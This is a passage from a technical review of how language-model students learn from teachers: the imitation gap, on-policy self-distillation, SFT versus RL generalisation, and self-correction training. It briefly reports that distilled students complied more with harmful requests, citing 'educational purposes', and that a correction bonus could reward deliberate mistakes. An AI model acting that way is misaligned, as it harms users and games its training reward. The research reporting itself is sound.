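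$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^*(a \mid s) \mid z\right].$$

In the two-door game this average is good enough, because opening either door reveals something about which is better. It is much worse in another of their examples, a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it, but the student can see only one step ahead. Starting in the middle, with ten steps on each side, a sensible student would walk toward one end and turn back if the goal wasn't there, reaching the goal in 19 steps on average. But the teacher goes left in half the games and right in the other half, so the student learns to step left or right at random until it sees an end, and takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal.

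Weihs and colleagues trained students in a two-dimensional version of the corridor, varying how far the teacher and the student could see. Students did almost as well as possible when both could see equally far. They did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further than they could, although the largest differences in how far they saw didn't always produce the worst students.

Asking the teacher for advice in the states the student reaches doesn't close this gap. In another of their tasks, one of four doors opens only with a fixed code and earns 1 point. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and two lose 2 points, and only the teacher knows which one earns points. The teacher always opens that door, so a student that copies it chooses among the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. The student would do best to discover the code and collect 1 point, but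 the teacher never demonstrates or recommends this.

| Training method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| RL only | 0 |
| Imitation only, including DAgger | −0.59 |
| Imitation combined with RL | −0.17 |
| Methods based on recorded demonstrations | −0.09 |
| ADVISOR | 1 |

Weihs and colleagues propose a remedy called ADVISOR, which trains a second copy of the student by imitation alone. The main student imitates the teacher where that copy can reproduce the teacher's actions, and learns mainly from reward elsewhere. In a realistic 3D simulator, students trained with ADVISOR reached a given point in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 79.0% for RL and 76.7% for imitation. They did slightly worse than students trained with RL at finding an object (29.9% against 31.6%).

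The method needs a reward, as do many other remedies for the imitation gap. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) instead has the developer specify in advance how large a penalty exploration is likely to carry. In both cases, the student cannot learn to explore from the demonstrations alone.

A developer who also trains the teacher can instead train it to behave in ways the student can imitate. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) reduces the teacher's reward when it acts in ways that its student can't imitate. According to *RAIL* (2026), which also adapts the teacher, the gap disappears if the teacher's extra information makes no difference to its actions once the student's observation is known. In the corridor, such a teacher would have to walk to one end and look, despite already knowing where the goal is. It would take longer to reach the goal than an ordinary teacher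 but would produce a better student. A developer who distils from another company's finished model can't adapt the teacher this way.

### Facts in the teacher's memory

When one language model copies another, both usually see the same prompt, so the teacher's advantage is more often knowledge stored in its parameters, such as a fact the student never learned.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues ran an early and influential test of imitation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of mostly ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better. But the models' accuracy didn't improve on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming,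 and sometimes fell. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong.

Thinking Machines cites this result as a drawback of off-policy distillation, but the study also supports a narrower conclusion. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples in the style of one factual test greatly improved accuracy on that test, so a student can gain accuracy by copying when the training text covers the subject. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the general failure to weak base models and too little imitation text, about a thousandth of the amount used in pretraining. The study is also old, and the later gains from SFT in competition mathematics are hard to explain as copied style.

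A related argument is that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess. The RL researcher John Schulman made this argument in a 2023 talk, and Kang and colleagues took it up in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). The averaging result from the previous section shows how this could happen. Suppose a teacher correctly answers questions about the birthplaces of 1,000 obscure scientists, 300 of whom were born in London, and the student has no information to tell the scientists apart. The student best fits the teacher's answers by saying "London" 30% of the time and naming other places the rest of the time. It never says that it doesn't know, because the teacher always knows the answer. With enough training the student could memorise these 1,000 answers, but it could still name a place when asked about another scientist it has never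 heard of.

On-policy distillation may not prevent this. A teacher that knows the birthplace gives a low probability to both the wrong town and "I don't know", so it penalises the honest reply as well as the guess. Training can teach the student to admit ignorance only if the training signal depends on what the student knows. For example, a developer could test the student first and replace the teacher's answer with "I don't know" wherever the student fails.

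### Showing the solution to a copy of the student

Several methods from 2026 give the teacher extra information on purpose. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt also contains feedback, such as an error message or the correct solution. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, write this as

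$$\pi^*(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t}),$$

where x is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the student's answer so far and f is the feedback. The student answers without seeing f, and training then proceeds as in ordinary on-policy distillation, but without a larger model.

The informed teacher advises on text the student wrote, much like in the set-up Ortega and colleagues propose, which should discourage the student from treating its own guesses as evidence. But the imitation gap remains. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that with forward KL the student can at best match the teacher's behaviour averaged over the possible hidden texts, as in the corridor.

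The same study measured how much the hidden text helps the teacher. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model continued the beginnings of failed answers, it reached a correct answer 77% of the time if it could see the reference solution and 37% of the time if it couldn't. With an unrelated solution, it succeeded 32% of the time, so the benefit came from the content of the reference solution. On partial answers that had passed a check, the reference solution added only 4 percentage points. The teacher can therefore help most where the student has gone wrong, which is also where its advice depends most on information the student lacks.

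Unlike the result of a coin toss, a mathematical solution is something a capable enough student could work out from the question. Some of the teacher's advice, such as a hint to check an earlier step, may also help with other problems. According to *DemoPSD* (2026), what the student learns from the teacher can change during training. At first the student mostly picks up the useful part of the signal and improves quickly. As it approaches the teacher's average behaviour, the remaining signal is mostly specific to each hidden solution, and the student starts to associate particular questions with their answers.

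*DemoPSD* calls the gap irreducible for a student of any size. Strictly, this is true only if the same question can appear with different hidden texts. If each training question has a single reference solution, a large enough student can close the gap by memorizing the solutions, but that would help little on new questions.

*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example of advice that doesn't transfer. An answer is a string of binary digits, which a checker accepts only if all the digits are the same. The student writes digits at random, so with ten digits it succeeds once in 512 attempts. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished answer and would write that digit in every position, so it always succeeds. But the student cannot know at each position whether that digit is 0 or 1. On average, the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often, which matches what the student already does,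 so distillation changes nothing.

SFT on the teacher's answers would solve this problem. Those answers are all 0s or all 1s, so the student would learn to repeat whatever digit it wrote first. The same habit traps the student in the two-door game. It works here because either digit is fine if used consistently, so the student's first digit can replace the hidden one. Ortega and colleagues allow for such cases, noting that an action is good evidence about θ if it comes first and determines θ. A teacher's choice of notation in a proof probably meets this condition, but a person's birthplace does not.

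More hidden information doesn't always make a better teacher. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared teachers that saw only the final answer, a full solution, or a solution and a long chain of reasoning. Adding the reasoning increased the initial difference between teacher and student but produced a lower score than the full solution alone.

Even a student that could match its teacher may get worse during training. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, under reverse KL, a small step towards a better teacher can reduce the student's reward. The numerical example below shows how, using the pattern of their proof.

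| | Excellent answer (reward 1) | Mediocre answer (0.5) | Bad answer (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 0.1% | 39.9% | 0.60 |
| Student | 1% | 79% | 20% | 0.41 |

The student differs most from the teacher on the mediocre answer, which it gives 79% of the time, so the update lowers that answer's probability. Most of that probability goes to the bad answer, which the student already gives more often than the excellent one. The bad answer gains over 12 times as much as the excellent one, and the average reward falls. If the student could match the teacher, further training would eventually raise its reward to 0.60, but a student without the teacher's information may never get that far.

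Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, uses a forward loss on the student's text and accounts for how early tokens affect later disagreement. They prove that, with this method and under certain assumptions, a small step towards a better teacher improves the student. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four sciences, DistIL generally scored higher than SDPO, a self-distillation method based on reverse KL. SDPO's best-of-16 score in biology dropped markedly after about 100 steps. DistIL's better loss doesn't remove the information gap, because the student still trains towards a teacher that has more information.

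*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) instead limits the teacher, much as the robotics methods do. The teacher and student share parameters and train together, and the teacher learns to earn reward while staying close to what the student would do without the extra information.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, reports that the same hidden information harmed models that reason at length and helped models trained to follow instructions. It concludes that information is riskier the more it depends on already knowing the solution, because the student may memorise it instead of learning from it. By that standard, an error message should be safer than a worked solution, and a student that can run its own code could get the same message once deployed.

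## Does learning from outcomes generalise better than copying?

A student that only copies can handle new tasks about as well as one trained by RL, provided it copies many varied solutions with the reasoning written out. The best-known experiment found that copying generalised worse, but its students copied short answers to prompts that never changed. In most of the successful cases, though, the solutions came from a teacher trained by RL, so copying has not replaced RL for making good teachers.

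Silver and Sutton would expect outcomes to matter more than this. Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated about 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They want rewards to come from measured effects, so a cake recipe would be judged by the people who ate the cake rather than by an expert who read the recipe. They argue that an agent without such contact with the world inherits the errors of the people it imitates. For example, an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits.

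AlphaProof learned from outcomes, but it also had a thousand times as many proofs to learn from, so it is hard to tell how much learning from outcomes helped. Comparisons of SFT and RL usually have the same problem, because the methods differ in the amount and variety of text and in the loss, as well as in the signal. When Piskorz and colleagues separated the effect of the loss from the effect of who wrote the text, they found that the loss mattered more.

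### Old games with new rules

The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became the slogan of this dispute. They first used some SFT to teach the answer format to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. They then trained it further with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each.

In their card game, the model had to make 24 from the values of four cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In their navigation task, the model had to follow written directions through a city. It used compass directions such as "north" to turn in training, but had to use relative directions such as "slightly left" in the test.

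| Task under the new rule | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of single steps that were correct. RL also did better when only the appearance changed. When the setting moved from New York to other cities, RL raised navigation success from 16.7% to 77.8%, or from 3 to 14 of the 18 test routes, while SFT lowered it from 16.7% to 11.1%.

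Most of the gap between RL and SFT under the new rules comes from SFT making the model worse, since RL gained only 3.5 points in the text version of the card game. RL also worked better when the model could see a checker's comments and try again. In a separate experiment, RL gained 0.5 points under the new rule with one attempt per game and 6.0 points with ten.

The navigation reward is a bigger problem for treating these results as evidence about learning from outcomes. The model earned +1 for a correct action at its current position and −1 for a wrong one, and it moved to the next scene only after a correct action, so it never saw where a wrong turn led. This is closer to DAgger than to learning from consequences, except that the student is told only whether its action was correct, not what the expert would have done. The largest differences in the table therefore show the value of practice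 with correction, and only the card game tests learning from a result. Even there, the image version penalised misreading the cards, which may help explain why RL improved the model's ability to recognise them.

Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on imperfect attempts that included the checker's comments. The student still failed under the new rule, and they concluded that the problem was SFT itself rather than its data. But without initial SFT, every RL run failed, because the model rambled and the checker could not score its answers.

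### What the copied answers lacked

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found a simpler explanation for the collapse. Every SFT prompt had stated the same rules, so a student could ignore that part of the prompt without making any training errors. They tested this with fake versions of the card game and of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In these versions, the prompt states new rules, but the program still scores answers by the old ones. A Qwen2.5-7B student that had copied only answers solved 93% of the fake Sokoban puzzles but none of those where the commands really had new names, so it had kept the skill and was ignoring the instructions.

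They then varied the stated rules during training, added written reasoning to the answers, or did both. These are the card-game results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Original rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
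| SFT, varied rules and reasoning | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL after a little SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Training on varied rules was enough for the student to cope when face cards counted as 5. It barely helped when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, the change Chu and colleagues had tested, because that version also needs arithmetic with numbers the student never practised. Training on examples that included reasoning overcame this, even when the rules never varied. In Sokoban, the student needed both varied rules and reasoning. With reasoning alone, Llama solved 21–43% of the puzzles with renamed commands, and with both it solved at least 95%. The five-card version of the card game was the only test where RL still did better than imitation.

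This doesn't show that outcomes are unnecessary, because the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by RL on the same games, and they kept only its correct solutions. The comparison may also be biased towards SFT. In the Sokoban RL training, they rewarded the model for matching an expert's move rather than for solving the puzzle, and the RL-trained Llama solved only 43% of puzzles of the kind it had trained on.

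Stopping early can also make SFT look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on maths, using about 20,000 problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the student was much better at maths but had gained little in other subjects and had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it followed instructions better than the base model. Its score rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems.

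The extra passes themselves seem to help. With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 problems gave 46.8%.

What the student copies matters at least as much. On the same maths problems, polished solutions without the exploratory reasoning gave 48.3% on GPQA-Diamond, and human-written solutions of mixed quality gave 38.4%, which is below the base model. Long solutions to Countdown, the number puzzle from the earlier distillation experiments, gave 53.0%. Countdown contains no science, so the student had probably picked up a way of working, such as trying something, checking it and going back. (Whether copied text can teach a student to correct its own mistakes is the subject of the next section.)

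These gains depended on the size of the student. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, even though it kept writing long answers, which is discouraging for distillation into very small models. The larger students also generalised in an unwelcome way, complying with harmful requests more often after training on long maths reasoning and sometimes writing in their reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes".

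Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same base model, with the same questions and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of total computation and RL is sensitive to reward design.

### Giving both methods the same amount of text

Even when SFT and RL use the same questions, RL usually trains on more solutions. A typical RL program samples eight answers to each question, while an SFT dataset often has one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, measured how much of RL's advantage this explains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve sets of other reasoning tasks, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. They then ran SFT on progressively more text.

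| Solutions for SFT | Approximate number | General reasoning compared with RL |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per question | 15,000 | Worse |
| As many correct solutions as RL saw | 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many solutions as RL saw, right or wrong | 138,000 | About equal |
| The same total, from a mixture of two models | 138,000 | Better |

The third row is surprising because about 70% of those solutions end in a wrong answer, and the student gets no signal about which ones. If the student needed a verdict on each attempt, adding this text should have hurt its performance. Hou and colleagues suggest that the failed solutions still contain many correct steps.

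They attribute the benefit of more text to its wider coverage of methods. They had another model label the methods in each solution, and it identified 138, most of them rare. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and students trained on them used those methods more often and with more success on questions outside maths.

They also prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer answering questions that each have K correct methods. In a single training step, RL spreads the student's probability evenly over all K, because every correct method earns the same reward. SFT reproduces the frequencies in its data. SFT generalises to new questions that require a method with a frequency of at least 1/log K, but succeeds at most half the time on questions that require methods with a frequency of 1/K or less. RL succeeds in both cases. With 100 methods, the two thresholds are roughly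 22% and 1%.

However, the even spread depends on the student starting with no preference between methods. Real models start with strong preferences, and RL often strengthens them.

The experiments are also limited as evidence about distillation, because the best mixture took 90% of its text from a copy of the same base model that had already been trained with RL, and only 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B. Copying could transfer what that model had learned through RL, and even improve on it, but it still depended on the earlier RL training.

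Part of the original gap may come from answers that couldn't be scored rather than from weaker reasoning. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per question, the student scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, while the RL-trained model scored 45.7%. Random guessing on this multiple-choice test would score about 10%, so the student's 1.1% suggests that it often didn't finish its answers or gave them in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

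RL still clearly generalises better than SFT in some experiments. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), models were trained on one task about predicting their own behaviour and tested on several others. With a Llama model, all three recipes that included SFT scored below the untrained model on average, and all three that used only RL scored above it. With Qwen3-8B, RL after SFT recovered most of the loss but still scored below RL alone. The paper attributes the failure to the narrow format of the copied answers, which again suggests a problem with the data, but it doesn't show that more varied answers would have solved it. For models that take images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes changing the data, by filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap.

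None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the verdicts. Doing so would require training two copies of a student on the same student-written answers with the same loss, giving one copy the true verdicts and the other shuffled verdicts.

### A distilled model against an RL-trained one

The comparison most relevant to distillation is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained two models from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, one with more than 10,000 steps of RL and the other with SFT on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared mostly with its much larger R1 models.

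| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME'24 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on the larger model's outputs | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on all four tests, and by more than 25 points on AIME'24. This is strong evidence that a student can become good at hard problems without experiencing outcomes itself. But the distilled model copied reasoning that a 671-billion-parameter model had developed through RL. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that RL alone raised R1-Zero's AIME'24 score from 15.6% to 71.0%. As in the Qwen3 comparison, the distilled model benefited from its teacher's earlier search.

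The comparison also provides little evidence about how the models would handle changed rules, because both were trained and tested on similar subjects. A developer can use both methods, since the Qwen3 model improved further when RL followed off-policy distillation.

### New problems, or the same ones more often?

A higher score can mean that a model solves problems it couldn't before, or that it solves the same ones more reliably. Researchers often use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, to tell these apart. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

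Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 99.4%. After RL, it might solve five of the problems 90% of the time and never solve the other five, giving a pass@1 of 45% and a pass@256 of 50%. RL has made the model far more useful, but has also halved the number of problems it can solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found that, in mathematics and programming, RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when both had few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The base models could already produce the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote. Distillation, by contrast, gave the student new reasoning patterns from the teacher and let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

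This is largely because RL, like on-policy distillation, can reinforce only what the student writes, whereas teacher-written text can contain something new. A weak student may therefore need to copy a teacher to learn what it can't yet produce itself.

Results at very large values of k need some caution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing gets a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

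More recent work mostly supports the finding on RL but qualifies it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested models on 120 AIME problems. For one model, RL raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, while pass@256 barely changed (61.6% before, 61.4% after). *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on factual questions, where RL's lead is large for up to 64 attempts and narrows towards 256. The paper concludes that RL adds few new facts and mainly makes suppressed ones easier to recall.

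RL sometimes enables a model to solve problems it previously could not. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. RL made some of them solvable, but as training continued the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the gain did not show in the total. Training only on the hardest problems, those with no success in eight rollouts, raised pass@256 above the base model's. Updates on easier problems could lower it. The narrowing may therefore come partly from continued training on problems the model can already solve, rather than from learning from outcomes as such.

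Developers score models under a token limit, so a base model may fail simply because it runs out of tokens. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a gain from RL as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. Such gains are rare, and much of the improvement comes from finishing in time and answering more reliably. According to a review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the current consensus is that RL sharpens a model's choices where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

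### Why outcomes might help in theory

The success of RL can seem paradoxical even when no outcomes are involved. Suppose a developer has a record of which of two answers people preferred. They can fit the policy directly to these preferences, or fit a reward model to them and then run RL against it. The second method often works better, even though the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the record does, and the student's own rollouts don't add any.

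Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two methods have the same optimum when the available policies and reward models are equally expressive, so that each reward model corresponds to one policy. They favour the explanation that the methods differ in practice because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In the card game, checking a formula takes three calculations, while finding one can mean searching up to 7,680 combinations of card order, operations and brackets.

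A simple checker takes few examples to learn. RL then has to consider only the policies that are best according to some simple checker, a much smaller set than all policies. The data needed to choose among candidates often grows with the logarithm of their number, so choosing among $2^{20}$ checkers would take roughly one fiftieth of the data needed to choose among $2^{1000}$ policies. When Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation by asking for two-word summaries, which are nearly as easy to produce as to check, the advantage of training on the model's own outputs disappeared.

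With a real checker, the case for RL is stronger than in this argument, because the verdict can contain information that the teacher's text doesn't. But the case for distillation is also stronger when the teacher writes out its search, because this shows the student how to produce an answer by checking many candidates. That procedure may be simple to copy even when the direct step from cards to formula is not. This fits the results of Lin and colleagues, whose Llama student failed under the 11, 12, 13 rule after copying bare answers but succeeded after copying reasoning.

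Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, argue that, for the same budget of data and computation, copying searches still works less well than methods that use a verifier, which can be as simple as a right-or-wrong mark. Their result mainly requires that the base model's correct solutions to a problem vary widely, for instance in length or style, and that the model beat its own average reasonably often. Under these conditions, the lead of methods that use a verifier grows as the model gets more tokens to think with. Setlur and colleagues also found an advantage for verification in maths experiments with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters.

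Suppose a model's correct solutions take 1,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 300. If the lengths follow a bell curve, about 16% take fewer than 700. A student that copies all of these solutions has to learn the long ones, with their detours, as well as the short ones. RL can instead favour the short solutions if the reward is larger when the model reaches the answer in fewer tokens.

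DeepSeek's result is consistent with the theorem, which applies to copying an expert that is not too different from the base model. R1's reasoning was far better than anything the 32-billion-parameter model was likely to produce on its own, and such a student can learn more from the teacher's solutions than from a verifier.

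## Can a student learn to recover from its own mistakes by copying?

A student that copies a teacher's checking and backtracking usually picks up both habits, and its answers often improve. The ability to correct its own mistakes is harder to copy. Students trained on corrections of mistakes they didn't make often miss their own, and the clearest gains in recovery come from training in situations the student itself got into.

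A student that repairs its mistakes within a few steps largely avoids the quadratic growth of errors. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asserts that off-policy distillation does not train this ability, but does not measure it. The long solutions that DeepSeek's distilled models copied do contain examples of recovery, but from the teacher's mistakes rather than the student's.

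### Revising a finished answer

Language models of 2024 were bad at finding mistakes in their own answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on 500 maths problems. After each answer, a second prompt warned that there might be an error and asked for a new solution, without revealing whether the first one was right. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, mostly because the model replaced right answers with wrong ones.

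"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" first tries to teach correction by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using the model's own text instead of a larger teacher's. STaR keeps only the cases where a second attempt fixed a wrong first attempt, trains on those, and repeats the cycle. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong answer with a separately written right answer to the same problem. Each method also has a version that adds pairs of right answers, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The last row of the table is the paper's own reinforcement learning method, SCoRe.

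| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. Where SFT helped, it mainly did so by teaching the model not to change its answers. Pair-SFT changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones than the untrained model did, but corrected hardly any more wrong ones. With right pairs in the data, its second attempts never changed a result.

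A second problem with SFT was that, as Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3% and close to the 60.6% it reached with SCoRe. But when it revised its own programs, its score fell by 1.8 points between attempts with Pair-SFT and rose by 12.2 points with SCoRe.

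Ordinary RL on both attempts does not solve this, even though the model trains on its own mistakes. On the training problems, a model can get as much reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it as by learning to correct itself, and in practice it learned to repeat itself. SCoRe discourages this repetition in two stages.

1. Training rewards only the second attempt and penalises any change in how the model writes its first attempts. The model keeps making its usual mistakes, so it can earn more only by fixing them.
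2. Training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$ to the second, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fixing a mistake earns an extra α, and spoiling a right answer costs α.

The bonus could reward a model for making mistakes on purpose. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, so a mistake followed by a correction earns 1 + α in total, more than the 2 points for two right answers. The model doesn't seem to have learned to do this, because first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

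Kumar and colleagues report a gain of 15.6 points in self-correction on the maths problems, from −11.2 to +4.4. Only 1.2 of those points come from fixing more wrong answers, and the other 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. SCoRe still fixed only 14.5% of its wrong first answers. The programming result is better evidence of recovery, because the share of problems fixed on the second attempt rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

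Replacing RL in the second stage with STaR, which trains the model to copy successful corrections, halved the improvement between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.2. The difference is 11 problems out of 500, so it is only modest evidence that RL works better than copying. The models also had only their own corrections to copy, and few of those were good. A teacher that already corrects itself well might give a student much better examples.

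### Copying a teacher that backtracks

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, supplied such examples after noticing that the same RL training helped one model much more than another. On Countdown, the number puzzle from earlier sections, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy after this training and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%. Before RL, Qwen already checked results and abandoned failing approaches fairly often. Llama rarely did, so RL had little to reinforce in it.

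They therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that included backtracking and checking, trained Llama to copy them, and then ran the same RL. Llama now improved at least as much as Qwen. When Llama instead copied solutions of the same length filled with placeholder text, it reached only about 30–35% after RL, so the extra length did not cause the improvement. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, provided they contained the same behaviours.

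The gains that Gandhi and colleagues report show that copying can make a student better at learning from outcomes, which is the opposite of what critics of imitation would expect. They do not show that copying alone teaches a student to fix its mistakes, because they came after RL. What the student copies also matters, since Qwen stopped using these behaviours after copying solutions with the reasoning left empty.

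Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, without using RL on the student. Its score on AIME'24 rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. To find out what the student was learning, they took 4,618 correct solutions by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and damaged them in various ways before training. In one experiment, they used the same number of solutions with wrong answers. The scores in these experiments are averages over four maths tests.

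| Solutions the student copied | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| Reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |
| Reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

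The student could learn from examples that contained many false statements, but it needed the steps in a sensible order. After training on shuffled steps, it had copied phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" without learning when to use them, and it began over 92% of its answers with one, before there was anything to reconsider.

Students that copied undamaged solutions did better than this. The student used about 10 such words per 1,000 tokens on the fairly easy MATH-500 problems and about 16 on the harder AIME'24 problems, and it wrote four times as much there. It reconsidered more on harder problems, which is consistent with having learned something about when reconsidering is useful.

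Accuracy is only indirect evidence of recovery, though. A student can raise its score by trying several methods and keeping the most convincing result, without noticing a mistake. Deleting steps also made the student's answers shorter, which could lower its score for reasons unrelated to recovery. Li and colleagues show that copied reasoning is useful when its parts fit together, but they don't show how often the student catches an error it has just made.

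### Planted mistakes and real ones

A developer could try to teach recovery directly by putting mistakes into correct solutions and adding the corrections. For "5 + 2 × 3", the training text might contain "2 × 3 = 8", then a note that this is a mistake, then "2 × 3 = 6". Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested this with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They planted one to four errors in 20% of the training solutions. They left the wrong steps out of the loss, so the student was trained to notice and correct errors but not to write them.

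In the test, each student continued a solution that had been cut off just after its first error. Some errors were planted, and others were real errors made by a copy of the same model trained only on clean solutions. In Sudoku, the Qwen student detected 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the real ones. In multiplication, the Gemma student detected 83% of planted errors and 20% of real ones. Qwen did best in multiplication, where it detected 78% of real errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted ones. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

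For multiplication, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted errors at each point where a model had gone wrong, and in at least 95% of cases these included the exact error the model had made. A lack of variety in the planted errors therefore doesn't explain the students' failure. The students also failed on tasks where checking a step is much easier than finding it, so difficulty in checking doesn't explain it either.

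One possible reason is that the student usually would not have written the planted error itself. It can learn to flag steps to which it assigns low probability, but it assigned high probability to its own errors when it wrote them. Training on planted errors would then teach it to catch mostly the mistakes it was unlikely to make.

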